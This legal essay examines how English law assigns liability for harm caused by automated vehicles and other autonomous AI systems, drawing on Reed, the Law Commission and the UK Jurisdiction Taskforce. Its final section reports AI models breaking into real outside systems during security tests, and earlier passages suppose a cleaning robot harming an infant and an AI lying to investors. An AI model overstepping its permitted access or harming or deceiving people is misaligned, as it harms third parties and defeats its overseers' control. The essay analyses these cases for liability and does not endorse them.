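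Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, which takes general responsibility for how the vehicle drives. If the vehicle keeps breaking traffic rules, the regulator can fine that company, require it to fix the problem, or suspend the authorisation. A taxi with nobody inside who could take over the driving also needs a licensed operator to oversee its journeys.

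The user-in-charge is the person who could take control but is not driving. If the car goes through a red light while driving itself, this person generally commits no offence. This immunity ends if the car signals the user to take over and the user fails to do so in the time allowed. It also covers only criminal liability, so an injured pedestrian could still sue a user-in-charge who had, for example, carelessly damaged the car's sensors, though she would have little reason to sue when an insurer is already obliged to pay.

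These reforms are taking effect in stages. The insurer's liability under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* has been in force since 21 April 2021. Insurance Business does not expect the 2024 Act to be fully implemented until late 2027. Part 5 of that Act, which provides permits for automated taxis and similar passenger services, has come first. Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* records that it came into force on 15 May 2026, except for a few provisions, including the civil sanctions for breaking the permit rules.

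The transport minister Simon Lightwood (2026), in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, described the permits as a key step in implementing the 2024 Act. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of vehicle safety, called the regulations a landmark in the University of Warwick's *Expert comment on the Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* (2026). In 2025, Waymo had announced plans for a driverless service in London, as had Uber with the British developer Wayve. Permits can last up to five years. During the pilots, safety drivers must hold a taxi or private hire licence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services*.

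The 2018 Act may not cover someone injured by one of these taxis. A permit to carry passengers does not by itself put a vehicle on the minister's list. And if a safety driver has to watch the road, the vehicle does not count as driving itself, so the victim will probably need to prove that the driver was careless, or claim against the company that employs the driver or developed the vehicle. The people most exposed to experimental vehicles may therefore have to rely on the older rules.

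### How closely Parliament followed Reed

The 2018 Act is close to what Reed recommended. It deals with one activity where existing law had a clear weakness, and it builds on motor insurance that drivers already had to buy. Reed told the Lords that existing law needed only "comparatively minor tweaks" in many areas. Section 2 leaves everyone else's liability unchanged, so negligence and product liability still determine who bears the loss after the victim is compensated.

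Even so, the Act goes beyond Reed's principle that whoever uses the technology can be made responsible for it, because the insurer neither used the car nor built it. Letwin thought liability would in effect attach to the car, which he called entirely new in insurance law. Reed did not seem to mind, probably because the insurer can then claim against whoever was at fault.

The 2024 Act is harder to reconcile with Reed's advice. He accepts safety checks in advance where the public needs reassurance, and he expected society to insist on them for cars. But he warned the Lords against regulating technology before anyone knows how people will use it. He could think of only one such law that had worked, the EU's electronic commerce directive, and he liked it because it mostly helped people do what they already wanted to do. The Act's permits for driverless taxis are somewhat similar. The rest of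 the Act creates a detailed system of authorisation, licensing and penalties for vehicles that were not yet on sale when Parliament passed it, and some of those rules may need rewriting once the vehicles arrive.

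## Can other autonomous systems be left to existing law?

Cars are unusual because everyone could foresee the danger and drivers already had to have insurance. For most other AI, Reed recommends "masterly inactivity", which means watching how people use the technology and changing the law only when a real problem appears.

A general AI regulator would need a mandate stating what it has to prevent or achieve. Reed thinks nobody can write a workable one for risks that are still unidentified. He also thinks that most laws made ahead of a digital technology have failed. One example is the EU's first directive on electronic money, from 2000, which put bank-like rules on a business that barely existed. Few firms applied for licences, and the EU replaced the directive in 2009. Tests strict enough for a car would also be excessive for a smart refrigerator, and Reed thinks AI is too varied for one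 regime to suit both.

He qualifies this for medicine and other high-risk uses that the state already regulates. A medical devices regulator has a mandate to keep unsafe devices away from patients, and can apply that mandate to diagnostic software much as it would to a scanner.

Lord Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, wants Parliament to act sooner. In a 2026 debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *AI Regulation Bill*, he called for a "cross-sector, principles-based" AI law now. Broad principles would partly avoid the refrigerator problem, since a duty to test products adequately would require more testing from a car maker than a fridge maker. But someone would still have to decide what counts as adequate testing for a risk that nobody has seen.

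Reed's arguments work better against a new regulator than against a new liability rule. A regulator has to know roughly what might go wrong because it tells companies beforehand what to do, whereas strict liability only settles who pays afterwards. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 already covers both cars and refrigerators, and Parliament did not have to predict how either would fail. Soyer and Tettenborn's proposal of strict liability for injuries and deaths caused by AI would work the same way. Reed would need another argument against it, perhaps that strict liability would discourage useful products.

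### "The law will find a solution"

Reed expressed confidence in the courts, telling the Lords committee that "the law will find a solution." In *Blame and Fault*, the law professor José Miola places this alongside Yeung's objection about the harm done in the meantime.

Reed used the word "solution" to mean a finding that somebody is "liable or not liable". A court that dismisses a victim's claim has therefore found a solution, even though she gets nothing. Reed's statement is true of any country with working courts, so it cannot show that the solutions will be good.

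The Lords committee was less confident than Reed. Its April 2018 report found that it was not "currently clear whether existing liability law will be sufficient" when AI malfunctions or harms users, according to New Law Journal's *How to sue a robot?* (2018). The committee asked the Law Commission to investigate, and also took up Reed's warning about foreign designers and the cost of litigation. It was closer to Reed on regulation, since it saw no need for a dedicated AI regulator, according to Bird & Bird's *Artificial Intelligence in the UK*.

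### A robot in a warehouse

Suppose a retailer's buyer is visiting a warehouse in Leicester when a wheeled robot that carries pallets turns into the marked walkway and breaks her leg. The robot's maker sold it with driving software installed. The warehouse company subscribes to an online service, from a different developer, that plans the robots' routes.

If an automated vehicle had hit her on the road, its insurer would have had to pay her without proof of fault. Here no insurer owes her anything directly. The warehouse company probably has public liability insurance, but the law does not generally require it, and the insurer pays only if the company is liable.

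Her easiest claim is probably against that company, under the Occupiers' Liability Act 1957. The Act requires whoever controls premises to take reasonable care to see that visitors are reasonably safe there, so she doesn't have to argue about whether the company owed her a duty. Much of her evidence can be ordinary facts, such as whether the walkway had a barrier, how fast the company let its robots travel, and whether staff had reported near misses. If fast robots were crossing an unfenced walkway, she can win without anyone explaining why this one turned.

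Reed's approach works well in a case like this. Matthew Lavy, a barrister who led the drafting of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's 2026 statement on AI harm, makes a similar point in the Law Gazette: "In the real world there's a user, someone who has decided to deploy AI".

But the company may have taken all reasonable care by buying a well-tested robot, following the instructions and putting up a barrier, which the robot then broke through. In that case, the visitor's claim against the company fails. If a contractor installed the robots badly, the company is generally not liable for that either, as long as it took reasonable care to choose a competent contractor and check the work. The visitor can sue the contractor or one of the developers in negligence, and ex post transparency would help her find out what went wrong, but she can win only if someone she sues was careless.

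A warehouse employee with the same broken leg would be in a better position. The Employers' Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969 treats the employer as negligent too if equipment is defective because a third party, such as the manufacturer, was at fault. Employers must also insure against injuries to their staff. Hospital patients may be in an even better position. A&O Shearman reports the Taskforce's view that an NHS trust could be liable for a fault in another company's diagnostic tool even after taking all reasonable steps, because a hospital cannot delegate its duty to keep patients safe. The trust would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

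So English law already has ways to make the user of a machine pay for a supplier's mistake. But these depend on the victim's relationship with the user, and a visitor to a warehouse doesn't have the kind of relationship they require.

### Is software a product?

The visitor can also bring a product liability claim against the robot's maker, since a robot is plainly a product. If the maker is abroad, she may be able to sue the importer instead, as the Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) describes. Suing the importer avoids some of the difficulty Reed saw in suing foreign designers, though the visitor would still need evidence about the robot.

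The online route-planning service is harder to deal with. The 1987 Act defines a product as goods or electricity, including components. On the usual reading, this covers software inside a physical product but not software supplied on its own or as a service ("pure software"). CMS's *UKJT consultation* says the same of chatbots.

The visitor's claim may therefore depend on how two companies divided their work. If the robot should have stopped for a person whatever its route, it is defective and its maker is strictly liable. If the robot relied on the online service to know where people were, the maker can argue that its machine worked properly, and the service's developer is outside the Act. The Act would have covered the same faulty code if the maker had installed it at the factory. Updates raise a related problem, because a maker has a defence if the defect did not exist when it supplied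 the product, and an update might introduce one a year later.

It is hard to see why an injured person's rights should depend on this. According to the Law Commission, one purpose of product liability is to put responsibility on those in the supply chain who can best reduce the harm and insure against it. The developer of the route-planning service fits that description.

There is still a case for excluding some software from product liability. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to treat rheumatic pain by applying grated horseradish for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a painful skin reaction, but the court held that inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A program that only gives advice is rather like the newspaper, while one that steers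 a heavy robot is more like a physical part of the robot, such as its brakes.

The EU has since included software in its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive covers software however the developer supplies it. The main exception is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Makers remain responsible for defects caused by updates under their control. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and they must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. If the warehouse were in Rotterdam and the route-planning service were new enough for these rules to apply, the visitor could claim against the service's developer without proving carelessness.

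The directive does not change English law. According to A&O Shearman, the Law Commission announced on 31 July 2025 that it intended to review the status of pure software. The 1987 Act still did not cover such software when the Taskforce published its statement a year later.

Reed could fairly easily accept extending the Act to software, because this would adapt an existing law to a gap that is already visible. The EU has ended up doing something similar. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* notes that the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability. The EU's AI Act does not deal with private compensation claims.

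### The Law Commission's warning and the Taskforce's confidence

The Law Commission warned in a July 2025 paper that AI could create liability gaps, especially where systems are highly autonomous and keep adapting. Its main example is a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning. The robot had never hurt anyone in an enormous number of tests, and its makers had followed every applicable standard. Nobody knows whether it mistook the infant for rubbish or calculated that the home would stay cleaner if the infant could not make a mess.

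The Commission thinks the makers would struggle to argue that the injury was unforeseeable, because even a very small risk can be foreseeable. But the family's negligence claim would fail if the makers had taken all reasonable precautions. The Commission also asks whether every harm from such systems will now count as foreseeable, since with AI "unexpected outcomes are expected". If so, the foreseeability test would no longer exclude many claims, and the outcome would depend almost entirely on whether someone was careless.

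This example makes the gap look wider than it is, because the Commission considers only negligence. A household robot is a physical product, and people are surely entitled to expect it not to injure a baby while cleaning. The family would have a good claim under the 1987 Act, though the makers might argue in their defence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The gap is much more serious when pure software causes the harm and everyone took reasonable care.

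People already suffer some injuries for which nobody has to pay, so the Commission does not treat every gap as a reason for reform. It asks whether a particular gap is unsatisfactory given the purposes of liability, which is close to Reed's own test. The paper makes no proposals for changing the law.

The Taskforce's statement followed in July 2026. In *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, Lavy, Munden and colleagues deal only with harm that nobody caused deliberately. They see "no conceptual reason why the law of negligence cannot be applied" to AI failures (quoted in Wiggin's *Liability for AI Harms*). They accept that nobody appears to have applied it that way so far, so their view is an expert prediction of what judges will do.

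Lavy acknowledged two possible gaps when the Taskforce launched the statement. One arises when it was reasonable to use the AI but it still caused harm. The visitor would face this gap if the warehouse company was careful. The other concerns causation, which Lavy considers more theoretical than real. According to the Law Gazette, he compared it with claims over mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos.

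In *Fairchild v Glenhaven*, the leading case, employees had breathed in asbestos while working for several careless employers, and it was scientifically impossible to prove whose asbestos had caused the disease. The House of Lords allowed claims against each employer that had materially increased the risk. This may not help the warehouse visitor much, because every employer in *Fairchild* had been careless with the same substance. Her accident could have been caused by a worn sensor, a lost network connection, badly trained software or an error in the route, and perhaps only one of these was anyone's fault.

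Her case looks more like *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, in which a premature baby lost his sight. Doctors had carelessly given him too much oxygen. That could have caused his blindness, but so could several conditions common in premature babies. The House of Lords refused to assume that the oxygen was to blame and ordered a new trial.

The Taskforce's views on evidence are more useful to the visitor. A&O Shearman explains that if a defendant failed to record or keep relevant information, a court can draw inferences against it or treat the claimant's evidence more generously. This would strengthen Reed's approach, because a company that cannot explain an accident would face a greater risk at trial.

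The visitor is unlikely to succeed against a company that supplied only a general-purpose AI model on which others built the robot's software. The Taskforce doubts that such a developer would owe a duty of care for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. Businesses that turn the model into a product, or use that product, are more likely to face the claim, and their contract with the model's developer may leave them to bear the loss.

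The Taskforce supports Reed's belief that English judges can fit AI into existing law, but takes no position on his further view that Parliament should mostly leave the law alone. Lavy said at the launch that the drafters had "deliberately avoided expressing an opinion of what the law should be". The Taskforce exists to promote the UK's legal systems to technology businesses, so it has some reason to present English law as ready for AI.

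### AI agents that broke into real systems

These questions arose in practice in 2026. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. CNN reported a similar incident in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026).

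Foreseeability should not be a serious obstacle if a victim sues in England. HSF Kramer notes that AI can find unexpected ways to achieve an objective, and a tester may not predict which system a model will enter or how. But anyone who sets a model to attack simulated computers can foresee that it may attack real ones if it can reach them. After the first disclosures, other companies would find it even harder to deny that they could foresee this.

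A defendant might instead argue that the model's own choice broke the chain of causation. According to Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), Lavy and colleagues compare autonomous AI with a child, whose even deliberate acts do not usually break the chain. The comparison fits these incidents well, because the models were attacking computers as their testers had asked.

The obvious defendant is whoever set up the test, but this is not always the model's developer. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing a Claude model when the model targeted a real software project. Anthropic had trained the model, but the institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The institute says no harm resulted, but if it had, a court might have had to consider the liability of both organisations.

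The Taskforce thinks developers are more likely to be liable the more their systems can do without human input, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce also concedes that courts may struggle to impose liability for highly autonomous systems unless tort law develops further. These views are compatible, because the developer becomes the obvious defendant as users do less, but judges may have to extend the law to hold the developer liable.

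Criminal law is less likely to help. The main hacking offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to know that the access is unauthorised, and testers who believed everything was simulated lacked that knowledge. The Law Commission describes a similar problem with an AI system that lies to a company's investors without any employee knowing.

A civil claim could still fail if the loss is purely financial. A company whose systems an AI agent has entered may spend heavily on investigators and lose several days' business without any injury or physical damage. English negligence law usually does not compensate such loss unless the defendant had taken on some responsibility towards the victim, and a stranger whose network a model happened to reach would struggle to show that. The potato growers in *Perre v Apand* also lost only money, but they sued in Australia, where the courts have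 been more willing to allow such claims.
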